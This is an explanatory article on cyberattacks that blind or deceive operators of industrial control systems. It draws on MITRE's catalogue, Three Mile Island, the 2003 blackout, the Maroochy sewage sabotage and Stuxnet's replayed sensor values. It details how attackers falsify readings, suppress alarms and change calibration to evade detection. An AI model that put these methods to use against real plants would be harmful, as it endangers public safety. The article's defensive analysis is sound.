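# Falsified and Blinded Operator Displays in Cyberattacks on Industrial Control Systems

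## How operators see a plant, and how attackers can falsify or remove that view

Industrial control systems are the computers, networks and field devices that run physical processes such as water treatment, electricity distribution and manufacturing. They are part of operational technology (OT), a wider term for all computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Operators seldom look at the process directly. A water utility, for example, may have tanks and pumps spread across a district and a single control room, where staff watch numbers and coloured symbols on a screen and send commands to the equipment. They know about the process only through the data that sensors, controllers and networks deliver.

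Attackers have exploited that dependence in two ways. Some cut off the readings, as in the December 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, which blinded a control centre and left crews to restore power by hand. Others replaced true readings with false ones, as the Stuxnet malware did by replaying recorded sensor values to controllers and screens. Engineers have long planned for sensors and communication lines that fail on their own, but in an attack somebody chooses which readings go wrong and when.

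### From the tank to the screen

The water level in a storage tank is one of the simplest readings in a plant. *An Implementation of SCADA Network Security Testbed* (2017) simulates a tank whose level runs from 0 to 100. The system gives a warning above 80 or below 20, and an alarm above 95 or below 5. If the tank stands at 60 and water flows in one unit a minute faster than it flows out, the level passes the warning mark after 20 minutes and the alarm mark after 35, and the tank overflows after 40 unless someone intervenes.

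The reading starts at a level sensor, which turns the height of the water into an electrical signal. A loose wire or a fouled sensor can make the reading wrong without any attacker. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors. The US non-profit MITRE describes how a PLC works in ATT&CK for ICS, its public catalogue of the methods attackers use against industrial control systems. On each cycle, the PLC copies the state of all its inputs into an internal table, runs its program on those values and then sends the results to its outputs. The PLC is therefore the first to use the reading, and its program may close the inlet valve when the level reaches 80 without any human involvement. Anyone who can change the program or overwrite the table can alter the value that the PLC acts on, the value that it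 passes on, or both.

A remote site may also have a remote terminal unit (RTU), which sends readings to a control centre and relays commands back. MITRE's *Assets* places it between the field devices and the control server, sometimes alongside gateways that translate one communication protocol into another. Every reading from the site passes through these devices, so a failed radio link or a disabled converter stops all the readings at once.

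The server of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system sits at the control centre, gathers readings from many sites and sends commands. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of how often such a server requests data from field devices. At the longer interval, a reading on the screen can be up to a minute old even when everything works. The server compares readings with acceptable ranges and may send new settings to the field based on them. It will accept false readings as real if the messages look like they came from the PLC.

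The server sends the level to the human-machine interface (HMI), the screen where operators see readings and alarms and issue commands. An intruder on the HMI computer can change the displayed level without altering anything else. In a large plant, operators rely heavily on the HMI's alarm list, since nobody can watch hundreds of values at once. The list depends on both the readings and the stored alarm limits, so changing either can keep it empty.

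Copies of the reading go on to the historian, a database of past values, events and alarms that engineers and business analysts use, often from the corporate network. Analysis software may draw on the historian or the server. This software includes state estimators, which calculate the most likely condition of a whole system from many imperfect measurements, and anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when behaviour departs from normal. None of these programs measures the tank directly, so if the reading is false, their calculations use a false value.

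### Loss, denial and manipulation of view

The usual vocabulary for attacks on this path draws heavily on *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015). The paper groups the common effects of attacks under loss, denial and manipulation, and applies these categories to what operators see, what they can command and, with some variation, safety systems. MITRE cites the paper in its own definitions.

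MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) covers a sustained or permanent loss of readings that takes hands-on work at the site to repair, such as a restart. MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) covers a temporary interruption that ends when the interference stops. While the readings are missing, the two can look identical from the control room. An attacker causes a denial of view by jamming the link to the tank for ten minutes, after which the level reappears. Wiping the RTU causes a loss of view, because the display stays empty until somebody drives out to replace or reload the RTU.

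In a manipulation of view, an attacker reports false information to operators or controllers. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) notes that the process may be in a very different state from the one reported. A PLC can act on a false reading as easily as a person can.

MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) describes a separate, lasting condition in which operators cannot issue any commands, even after the interference has ended. An operator who has lost only the view can still order the inlet valve shut but cannot check that it closed, while one who has lost only control can see the level rising but cannot stop it from the control room. Incidents often involve both losses, since the same devices carry readings and commands. MITRE lists the 2025 attacks on Polish energy facilities and the 2026 attacks on US water utilities under both headings.

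The catalogue has far more examples of blinding than of deception. Nine entries illustrate loss of view, while the April 2025 version of the page on manipulation of view had two, Stuxnet and Industroyer (later malware aimed at power grids). Part of the reason is probably that deception is harder. Assante and Lee judge that simply disrupting a control system is significantly easier than manipulating a process in a designed way, and creating a convincing false picture requires similar knowledge of the plant. But a successful deception is also less likely to be found and reported, so the count is weak evidence of how often attackers have tried deception.

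### Four things that can happen to the tank's reading

In the earlier example, the tank is at 60 and filling by one unit a minute. The crudest attack blocks the messages that carry the level, so the screen goes blank or shows a communication fault. The operators know they have lost the reading, and they have 40 minutes before the level reaches 100 to send someone to check the tank and, if necessary, close the valve by hand.

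The display could instead freeze at 60. The same blocked messages can cause this if the HMI keeps showing the last value it received without marking it as old. An attacker can also freeze the value deliberately. MITRE's categories do not separate these cases cleanly, because the method may be denial while the effect on the operator is closer to manipulation. A frozen value is a clue, since the level of a tank in use rarely stays exactly the same for long.

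A false value that moves in a plausible way leaves no such clue. *Attack Rules* (2021) gives an example from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. An attacker who only holds the inlet valve open will be noticed, because anyone watching the SCADA screen can see the water level rise too high. If the attacker also falsifies the level reading and keeps it between the low and high limits, no alarm sounds and the SCADA system does not report the attack. The false reading serves only to stop people from reacting to the open valve, and adds nothing to the physical damage.

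*MiniCPS* (2015) reports the same progression in practice, using a simulation toolkit for industrial networks. The researchers first altered the valve command on its way from the HMI to the PLC. The tank filled, but the PLC reported the rising level correctly, so the HMI could still have raised an alarm. They then extended the attack to alter the level reading on its way back to the HMI as well. Moving the attack to a physical testbed required only minor modifications.

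An attacker's remaining option is to leave the reading alone and silence the alarm. The screen correctly shows 96, but no alarm appears. MITRE's *Alarm Suppression* (2020) notes that attackers can disrupt alarms without disrupting the rest of the reporting. They can also change the alarm limits, which MITRE's *Modify Alarm Settings* (2020) treats separately. If someone moves the tank's high alarm from 95 to 100, on a scale that ends at 100, no reading can exceed it. An operator who happens to look at the level will still see that something is wrong, but in a control room with many tanks, operators usually look because an alarm has prompted them.

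### Operators who know they are blind, and operators who do not

The most important distinction in this subject is between a blank screen and a plausible false value. Operators who know they are blind can telephone the site, send a crew or stop the process. NIST recommends designing OT systems so that they can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to manual operation, in which people run the equipment by hand. Somebody has to decide to take those steps, and deceived operators who see a level of 60 have no reason to.

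A falsified view may also lead operators to do the damage themselves. MITRE warns that they may issue inappropriate commands that cause faults or catastrophic failures. NIST likewise says that attackers could send operators inaccurate information either to disguise unauthorised changes or to provoke inappropriate actions. Suppose the screen shows the tank at 10 when it is really at 60, and an operator following correct procedure starts another pump. If that doubles the net inflow, the tank overflows in 20 minutes instead of 40. A security system that looks for unauthorised commands would not detect this, because the command is valid and comes from an authorised person.

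Deception of this kind also undermines how plants establish that they are safe. Wyman (2017), in *Consider the Consequences*, quotes an argument by Anderson and Price that traditional methods start from equipment failures or human error. A cyberattack can instead use trusted equipment to present false information, which in their view invalidates the basis of the analysis. I think some safety studies still have value, because a relief valve that works by pressure alone is unaffected by what the screen shows. But any safeguard that relies on the operator noticing and responding needs to be reassessed.

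Losing the view of a plant is dangerous even when operators know they have lost it. The process keeps running, and in our example the tank overflows after 40 minutes, while a crew may be an hour away. Staff who are used to unreliable radio links may also mistake a deliberate outage for a routine one and wait for it to clear. Attackers can encourage such mistakes. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) describes false reports of other errors, which draw attention away from the real source of the problem.

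### Why the place of the tampering matters

Engineers often arrange an industrial network in numbered levels, following the Purdue model. *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Srinivasan and Karimi, 2025) describes the model as placing sensors and valves at level 0, controllers at level 1, and the HMI and local historian at level 2, with site-wide systems and business networks above. Readings travel up through the levels, so a false value corrupts the data at every level above the point where it enters but leaves the data below intact.

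Participants in a security exercise on a water testbed attacked several of these points. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) lists attacks that disconnected the wiring behind a sensor reading, attacks that reprogrammed a PLC to falsify the water level on the SCADA display, and one that changed a tank's level in the HMI. The table shows how each kind of tampering affects the other copies of the reading, assuming the historian takes its data from the SCADA server.

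| Where the value becomes false | Value the PLC acts on | Value in the SCADA server and historian | Value on the HMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the sensor or its wiring | False | False | False |
| In the PLC, only in what it reports | True | False | False |
| On the network between PLC and server | True | False | False |
| In the HMI | True | True | False |

Tampering at the sensor has the widest effect, because the PLC and every screen and program downstream receive the same false level. The PLC acts on that level, so the attacker may not need to send it any harmful command. A reading stuck at 30, for example, is enough to keep the inlet open. Tampering at the HMI affects less of the system. The historian still holds the true level, as does a second screen fed directly by the server, and an engineer who compares either one with the HMI will find the discrepancy.

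That comparison only helps if the copies have different origins. Ten displays fed by one sensor all show the same measurement, and a backup control centre that polls the same RTU will receive the same false level. A second sensor wired to the same PLC guards against failure of the first, but a reprogrammed PLC can falsify both readings. SCADA systems usually have plenty of redundancy, but NIST cautions that it may not be a sufficient countermeasure against a malicious attack. Operators also need an independent measurement that reaches them by a path the attacked system cannot alter. For the tank, this could be a gauge on the wall that a person reads.

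Message authentication has a similar limit. MITRE recommends digital signatures or comparable codes so that a receiver can check where a message came from. These would stop the alteration in transit that *MiniCPS* describes, but not a false signal from the sensor, because the PLC would sign that signal and send it on.

### What MITRE lists as detection

For loss of view, MITRE states that "No standard detection method currently exists for this technique." The same sentence appears in MITRE's *Detection of Denial of View* (2025) and *Detection of Manipulation of View* (2025), and in its entry for loss of control. An operator can see that a screen is blank, so the statement seems odd in that case, though telling an attack from a broken modem is harder. For manipulation of view, the statement can be taken literally.

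MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records 302 analytics, or descriptions of suspicious activity to watch for, in the industrial part of the catalogue's October 2026 release. Several address the methods attackers use to produce these effects. For blocked readings, MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026) suggests looking for a device that has stopped sending its expected reports, with no alarm or maintenance to explain it, but still answers when the server polls it directly, which a device without power could not do.

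To detect false readings, MITRE's *Detection of Spoof Reporting Message* (2025) includes a check for values that are improbably steady while the process is known to be changing, which would catch the frozen tank reading. Another analytic compares the reported value with an independent measurement of the same quantity, but as written, it looks for a disagreement that coincides with a mismatch in the sender's hardware address. A device impersonating the sender on the network would produce both signs, but a reprogrammed PLC would produce only the disagreement because it reports under its own address. Requiring both signs would therefore miss one of the attacks from the hackfest. Each plant must also choose how much disagreement to tolerate, and a false level within that margin would go undetected.

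Silenced alarms are easier to detect, provided that the reading is accurate. MITRE's *Detection of Alarm Suppression* (2025) proposes searching the process history for values that crossed a known limit without triggering an alarm, and for alarms that were disabled without a recorded operator action, typically within 10 to 30 seconds. The first check would flag the tank at 96 with an empty alarm list, but not if the attacker had also falsified the level, because the history would then show no crossing.

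## Before Stuxnet: accidental blindness and the first sabotage of alarms

Misleading displays contributed to serious accidents long before anyone is known to have falsified one on purpose. Two examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, both of which official investigators reconstructed almost minute by minute. In 2000, a former contractor in Queensland, Australia, sabotaged a sewage system and its alarms, and for weeks the staff blamed their new equipment.

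### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

The reactor at Three Mile Island kept the water around its core under high pressure so that it would not boil. Just after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that carried heat away from this water stopped. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The core still needed cooling, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat after shutdown. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

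During the Three Mile Island accident, a light in the control room led the operators to believe that a valve had shut when it was stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, because its owner recognised that operators needed to know the valve's position. The light was wrong only when the valve failed to respond to the signal, which was the problem that had prompted its installation.

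The water gauge misled the operators too. They judged how much water was in the system from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began turning to steam, which pushed water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the system was losing water. The reactor vessel had no gauge to show whether water covered the core. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that other instruments also gave inadequate or misleading information.

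Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so a few minutes later one of them, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising pressurizer level had made the injection seem excessive. More than a third of the cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

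The control room did have correct evidence of a leak. Under one procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve indicated that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe had often run close to 200°F because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water at the bottom of the containment building. Soon after 5:00 the main cooling pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators turned off the pumps to protect them, which stopped the forced flow through the core. More than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes, and the President's Commission found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

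Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, though accounts differ on why. An engineer from the reactor's supplier had asked about that valve in a conference call shortly after 6:00. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By then, as much as two-thirds of the core had been uncovered.

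### August 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

On August 14, 2003, the grid around Cleveland was weakening, and both FirstEnergy, the local utility that ran the lines, and MISO, which oversaw grid reliability in much of the Midwest, should have noticed. MISO ran a state estimator and fed its results to a program that tested what would happen if another line failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced how both organisations lost their monitoring tools that afternoon.

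| Time (EDT) | Power lines | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 14:54 | | The backup server for the alarms fails, after the main one |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects | |
| 15:32 | A second major line disconnects | |
| 15:41–15:42 | A third major line disconnects | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that the system is not updating |
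| 16:04 | | MISO's estimator is fully working again |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects and the cascade begins | |

MISO's estimator first failed because its model still showed an out-of-service line in Indiana as connected. An analyst switched off the estimator's automatic runs to correct the model, then forgot to switch them back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because another line had disconnected in the meantime and the model did not include that change. MISO therefore had no early warning of what the next line failure would do.

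FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped without displaying a message, and the empty alarm list made it look to the operators as if nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility telephoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or log entry for it. Over the next hour, they relied on their outdated information to discount what other people told them.

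The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them at 15:08. They thought this had solved the problem and did not check with the operators that alarms were working. The operators had not reported any problem with the alarms. The Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists among the causes FirstEnergy's lack of procedures to keep operators continually aware of whether their monitoring tools worked.

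FirstEnergy's operators eventually learned about the failed lines and unstable voltages from phone calls by neighbouring utilities, MISO and power plants. By 15:42 an operator had concluded that the computer system was at fault, but three major lines had already failed. *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the Task Force's finding that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. FirstEnergy did not do so, and after 16:06 the failures spread within minutes across eight US states and into Canada, cutting power to about 50 million people.

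According to BTW Media's retelling of the official chronology, the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, some 50 minutes after the alarms had failed, so it would be wrong to say that the software fault blacked out the Northeast. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body that set reliability rules, goes further. It rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming the trees. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the failed alarms do explain why the operators did nothing during an hour when they could have acted.

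### Maroochy: sabotage that looked like teething trouble

Maroochy Shire, a district north of Brisbane, had 142 sewage pumping stations that reported by radio to a central computer. The contractor Hunter Watertech had recently installed the control system, with Vitek Boden as its site supervisor. Boden resigned in December 1999, applied to the local council for a job and was rejected in January 2000. Pumps then began stopping when they should have been running, stations lost contact with the central computer, and alarms failed to arrive.

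Staff had good reason to suspect the new system. Mark Tripcony, operations coordinator at the water service, recalled in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that they first blamed interference from a neighbouring SCADA system or poorly implemented software. Hunter Watertech reinstalled and checked everything, but the faults continued. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the engineers could see little more than simple messages such as "pump running" or "tank full", because the system kept no log of commands or radio traffic. They installed a logging program in early February.

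The log made it possible to check where the messages came from. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* describes how a Hunter Watertech investigator named Yager found that the corrupting messages carried the identity of one station. Yager went there, found the equipment working properly and untouched, and gave the station a new number. Any further message under the old number had to be false, and such messages kept coming. Tripcony instead remembered the discovery happening late one night, when an engineer changing settings at the pumping stations saw somebody changing them back. This went on for about half an hour.

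By March 16 the investigators were sure that a person was responsible. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first faults to late January, so by its account the trouble was mistaken for malfunction for nearly two months. In the court case, the offences began on February 9, which shortens that period to about five weeks. The part that prosecutors could prove may be shorter still, since Abrams and Weiss report that the jury convicted Boden on counts concerning intrusions from about February 28, and some of the earliest faults may have been ordinary malfunctions.

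On March 16 Yager temporarily excluded the false messages, but the intruder briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network and returned under another station's identity. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* classifies that lockout as a denial of view. The central computer could no longer control the pumps properly, so the council sent workers to run them by hand, but they could not keep up. On March 26, ten days after the investigators had recognised the sabotage, a pumping station overflowed and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into drains, a tidal canal and the grounds of a hotel.

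The clearest attack on alarms came on the last evening, April 23. In about an hour and a half, the intruder disabled the alarms at four stations and kept them from reporting to the central computer. Tripcony said that Boden had at one point turned off every alarm in the system, but the court evidence supports this for only the four stations.

Police stopped Boden's car around 10:00 that night and found radio equipment and a laptop that matched the logged intrusions. Some accounts call this a chance traffic stop. Abrams and Weiss do so in their overview, but later write that Boden was already under surveillance. Computerwoche reports that private investigators had posted cars along the bridges and overpasses to watch for Boden's vehicle. At the trial, the defence argued that faults or staff errors could have produced the messages, and pointed to identical ones from two other addresses. Engineers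 testified that maintenance staff had sent those while trying to repair the damage.

Boden received two years in prison. Queensland Judgments records that an appeal court set aside six of his 30 convictions in May 2002 but left the sentence unchanged. The number of faults did not return to normal until October 2000, which suggests that months of altered settings were hard to undo.

### Perrow's normal accidents

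The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with Three Mile Island as the leading example. He classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see directly. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly causes the next, with little slack and no easy way to pause. When a system has both properties, several small failures will eventually combine in a way that operators cannot understand before the damage is done. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds connections that can fail or mislead.

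Three Mile Island fits much of Perrow's argument. A stuck valve, a misleading light and a rising water level produced a combination of signs that none of the crew had seen before, in operation or training. The light was a safety improvement that made matters worse. The President's Commission also called such an accident "eventually inevitable", but it blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, all of which people could fix. Thirteen months earlier, after operators at another plant had turned off emergency cooling, an engineer at the reactor's supplier described almost exactly the mistake the crew would make and asked for clear new instructions, but none followed. People could therefore have understood this combination, although the crew did not understand it in time. A defender of Perrow could answer that large organisations receive many warnings and can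 tell which one mattered only in hindsight.

One test of whether operators lacked data or misunderstood it is whether an expert who read the same instruments correctly would have found the fault. At Three Mile Island, the expert would probably have found the leak. The valve light was misleading, but the pipe temperature, the falling pressure and the water in the containment building all pointed to an open valve. The control room also displayed the pressure and temperature from which a trained person could work out that the water was boiling. The failure was mainly one of comprehension, and the misleading light helped cause it. US regulators later addressed both problems by requiring a direct indication of the valve's position and a meter showing how close the water was to boiling.

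The same expert in FirstEnergy's control room would have done much worse, because an empty alarm list could not show which lines had disconnected. The expert might have suspected that nothing was updating, and would have taken the telephone calls more seriously, but would still have needed someone else's data to find the problem. MISO's estimator also failed because its model lacked the true status of two lines. Perrow's theory explains little of this. For the first hour the grid deteriorated slowly enough for people to act, and an automatic warning that the alarm software had stopped would have removed much of the confusion. Tight coupling mattered mainly after 16:06, when the failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

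Until the logging program was running, investigators at Maroochy lacked the data to recognize the attack. A malicious command and a software fault left the same trace, a pump in the wrong state, so no analyst could have told them apart. The faults unfolded over weeks, so time pressure does not explain the delay. Perrow's theory concerns failures that combine by accident, but at Maroochy someone who knew the system well chose them. When Yager blocked one false identity, the intruder switched to another.

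## Stuxnet: recorded sensor values replayed to controllers and screens

Staff at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran had plenty of data, unlike the investigators at Maroochy, who had too little to recognise an attack. But some of it was false while the malware Stuxnet was attacking. Stuxnet existed in at least two versions. One, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the plant's centrifuges. This version replayed Stuxnet's best-known recording, a 21-second loop of sensor values, which gave false readings to the plant's own control program as well as its staff. Another version, which appeared in 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed. Popular accounts often merge the two into a single attack, in which centrifuges raced out of control while operators watched a recording of normal readings.

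Much of what outsiders know about Stuxnet comes from the security company Symantec and from Ralph Langner, a German consultant on control-system security. In his 2011 talk *Cracking Stuxnet, a 21st-century cyber weapon*, Langner said that the United States was the leading force behind it and that Israel was involved.

### Natanz and its fragile centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. This leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in the lighter isotope, which is used in reactors and bombs. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants pipe many together into a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade held 164 centrifuges in 15 groups, or stages. Gas entered at the tenth stage, and the enriched and depleted gas left at opposite ends.

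Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was based on a European design that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen in the 1970s. Its rotors kept breaking. Iran tolerated this because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed, but it needed a way to keep a cascade running when individual machines stopped working. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed how the plant did this from Stuxnet's code and press photographs of the control room.

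When vibration showed a problem with a centrifuge, three fast valves isolated it from the pipes, and staff could replace it while the rest kept spinning. A screen in the control room showed running centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey. Grey dots were common enough at Natanz to appear in official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008.

Isolating several centrifuges in the same stage raised the pressure in the others, which work close to a vacuum. A moderate rise in pressure forces more gas into the rotor and strains its wall, and at about 100 millibar, a tenth of atmospheric pressure, the gas turns solid at room temperature. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve with its own small pressure controller. When the pressure passed a set limit, the valve opened and released gas into a dump system that other enrichment plants keep for emergencies. Langner judges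 that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without this protection.

### The pressure version: 21 seconds in a loop

Somebody submitted a copy of the pressure version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it for years. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed it for Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) and found that it attacked the protection system's controllers.

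Stuxnet took over the step in which a controller copies its sensor signals into the internal table that its program reads. At first it passed on the true values, so the plant ran as usual. It waited roughly a month for steady conditions, because a recording of a disturbed plant would have been useless as a disguise. For example, valves had to stay still through 300 successive snapshots, and most of the pressures it checked had to be in the expected range.

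Stuxnet then stored 21 snapshots of the plant's signals, taken one second apart, and repeatedly fed them into the table in place of the current values. While the recording played, Stuxnet closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade under attack. It blocked both ends of the cascade completely and left the stage where gas entered fully open, so gas kept flowing in and could not get out.

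The plant's own program kept running during the attack. It read pressures and valve positions recorded beforehand, found nothing to correct, and sent commands that no longer reached the valves. McDonald and colleagues add that Stuxnet blocked all changes to the equipment for about the last seven minutes. An operator who had become suspicious by then would have had neither accurate readings nor control of the equipment.

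The attack moved to its final steps when the pressure near the gas inlet exceeded five times its expected value, or after about two hours at most. Stuxnet then restored the true signals and began waiting again. Langner infers from this close monitoring that the attackers wanted to wear out the rotors gradually. Letting the pressure rise until the gas solidified would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. McDonald and colleagues describe the intended effect as more violent. They think five times the normal pressure could have significantly damaged the enrichment system and might even have solidified the gas.

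### Why the alarms were deceived too

In a 2011 talk, Langner compared the replay to a heist film in which thieves replace a security camera's feed with recorded video. In a later retelling, he stresses that the attackers needed the replay mainly to keep true readings from the control program, which was still running and would have acted on them without waiting for a person. Fooling the operators, which the film comparison suggests was the main purpose, was secondary. Langner (2017), in *Stuxnet und die Folgen*, also complains that the media made too much of the false displays in the control room.

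The recorded values were within their alarm limits when Stuxnet stored them, so the alarm software at Natanz could work correctly and still raise no alarm when they were replayed. The attackers did not have to disable alarms, as the intruder at Maroochy had, or leave altered settings that engineers could find.

The exhaust valves were harder to manipulate because their pressure controllers had their own sensors and did not depend on the table in the main controller. The pressure controllers also had small displays in the cascade hall, where a passing maintenance worker could have seen the pressure rising. Langner concludes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet overcame both obstacles by changing the pressure controllers' calibration. No pressure sensor is perfectly accurate, so the controller corrects the raw signal with stored values before using it. With false values, it would treat any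 signal as normal pressure, so the display would look right and the exhaust valve would stay shut.

Stuxnet also had to manipulate the sensors at the cascade's inlet and outlets in the same way. Otherwise the blocked flow would have produced a high reading at one point and low readings at the others, which would have stopped the gas supply and set off an alarm.

The plant's second layer of protection had its own measurements, but the main controller could change how that layer interpreted them. An attacker who compromised the main controller could therefore falsify the readings used by both.

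### The speed version: a program that stood still

The later version, which an antivirus company in Belarus discovered in June 2010, attacked the drive system, where a smaller controller set the speed of a cascade's 164 motors through frequency converters (programmable power supplies). After about 13 days of observation, Stuxnet ordered the centrifuges to spin at 84,600 revolutions per minute, compared with a design speed of about 63,000, in a run lasting 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it ordered them to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again, over 50 minutes. The IR-1 centrifuge vibrates strongly at certain speeds below its normal one, and each pass through those speeds can crack a rotor.

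Analysts agree that Stuxnet halted the plant's own program on the drive controller during these runs. The halted program could not react to its inputs, so Stuxnet did not need to falsify them. According to Langner, the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the speed version recorded and replayed sensor inputs. He adds that the pressure version's method would not have worked on the smaller controller.

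Accounts differ on what the screens showed. In Langner's explanation, monitoring software read the speeds from the controller's memory, which the halted program no longer updated, so the last normal values stayed there. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* instead describes Stuxnet recording earlier operating frequencies and playing them back to the monitoring software through the Windows computer that communicated with the controller. The speed version may therefore also have used some form of playback, though not the replay of inputs to a running control program.

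The result would have been much the same for an operator. A centrifuge's speed, unlike a tank's water level, is supposed to stay constant, so a frozen value looked normal and the attackers could use a cruder disguise.

| | Pressure version | Speed version |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known date | November 2007, when someone submitted a copy for scanning | June 2009, from a date in the code |
| System under attack | Cascade protection | Centrifuge drives |
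| Physical effect | Gas pressure rises | Rotors speed up or slow down |
| Plant's own program | Runs on recorded inputs | Stands still |
| Readings on screens | A 21-second loop | Normal speeds, frozen or played back |
| Length of one attack | Up to a little over two hours | 15 or 50 minutes |

Stuxnet also deceived engineers who looked at the controller's program instead of its readings. According to the *Stuxnet dossier*, when someone used an infected computer to read the program back from the controller, the malware returned a copy without the malicious additions. The dossier also notes that if the program Stuxnet halted included the routine for an orderly emergency shutdown, operators who realised something was wrong could not have shut the system down safely.

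The 2010 version still contained the pressure code, which confused the first analysts. Symantec's researchers considered the code unfinished because a missing piece kept it from running. Langner (2011) doubted that anyone had disabled it on purpose and suggested that the missing data might belong to the plant's own software. Symantec's discovery of the 2007 copy settled much of the argument, because that copy contained the complete pressure attack, so the more complex method had come first. Langner had also assumed that the simpler method came first, and he accepted that the order was the reverse.

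### What the false readings could not hide

Broken centrifuges were the most obvious sign of the attack. The speed version left the protection system alone, so that system continued to detect vibration and isolate failing machines. More grey dots would have appeared in the control room while the speed readings stayed normal. But grey dots had been common at Natanz from the start, so an engineer who saw more of them had good reason to suspect poor manufacturing. Varying the attack between high and low speeds probably made the failures harder to explain.

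People in the cascade hall might also have heard the attack, because a centrifuge's pitch changes with its speed. In 2013 Langner wrote that experienced staff would have noticed the change if they had taken off their ear protection. In a later retelling he was more confident, saying that nobody who could hear could have missed it and that the hall fell silent when the rotors slowed down. He bases his argument on the physics and on video from the hall, not on testimony from anyone who worked there.

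The change may also have been smaller than he assumes. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that heavy rotors take a long time to slow down, and that the frequency might have fallen by less than 200 hertz, from a nominal 1,064, before the attack ended. That would lower the pitch by three or four semitones at most. An attentive listener would still hear the drop, but the centrifuges would not go silent.

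The best physical clue to the pressure version was in the dump system, where Langner reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticed more uranium hexafluoride than usual. McDonald and colleagues describe Stuxnet opening most of a set of "auxiliary valves" near the end of an attack, but Langner interprets the first fifteen as the stages' exhaust valves. If both are right, the final step would have released the excess gas into the dump system. The inspectors' finding is consistent with the attack, but frequent ordinary breakdowns would also have put gas there.

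Real sensor readings fluctuate slightly at random, so an exact repetition of those fluctuations would be a sign of replay. Over two hours, a 21-second recording would play more than 340 times. On a screen that took a new reading every five seconds, the pattern would return every 105 seconds. A person would be unlikely to notice the repetition in the last digits, but a program could easily find it by comparing each stretch of stored readings with earlier ones. The test would work less well on coarsely rounded values, which often repeat in a steady plant anyway. McDonald and colleagues also describe separately stored values for some of the pressures, so those readings may have been constant instead of looping. Researchers later developed a theory of replay detection, but no public evidence shows that anyone at Natanz searched for a replay.

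Examining network traffic would have exposed the later version quickly. Every five seconds, infected monitoring computers sent the controllers requests for data that the plant's own program did not contain, and Langner says that a properly equipped laboratory could not have missed these requests. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him in 2012 that Iran had apparently done no substantial investigation and had followed the findings on his blog.

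### The estimate of 1,000 centrifuges

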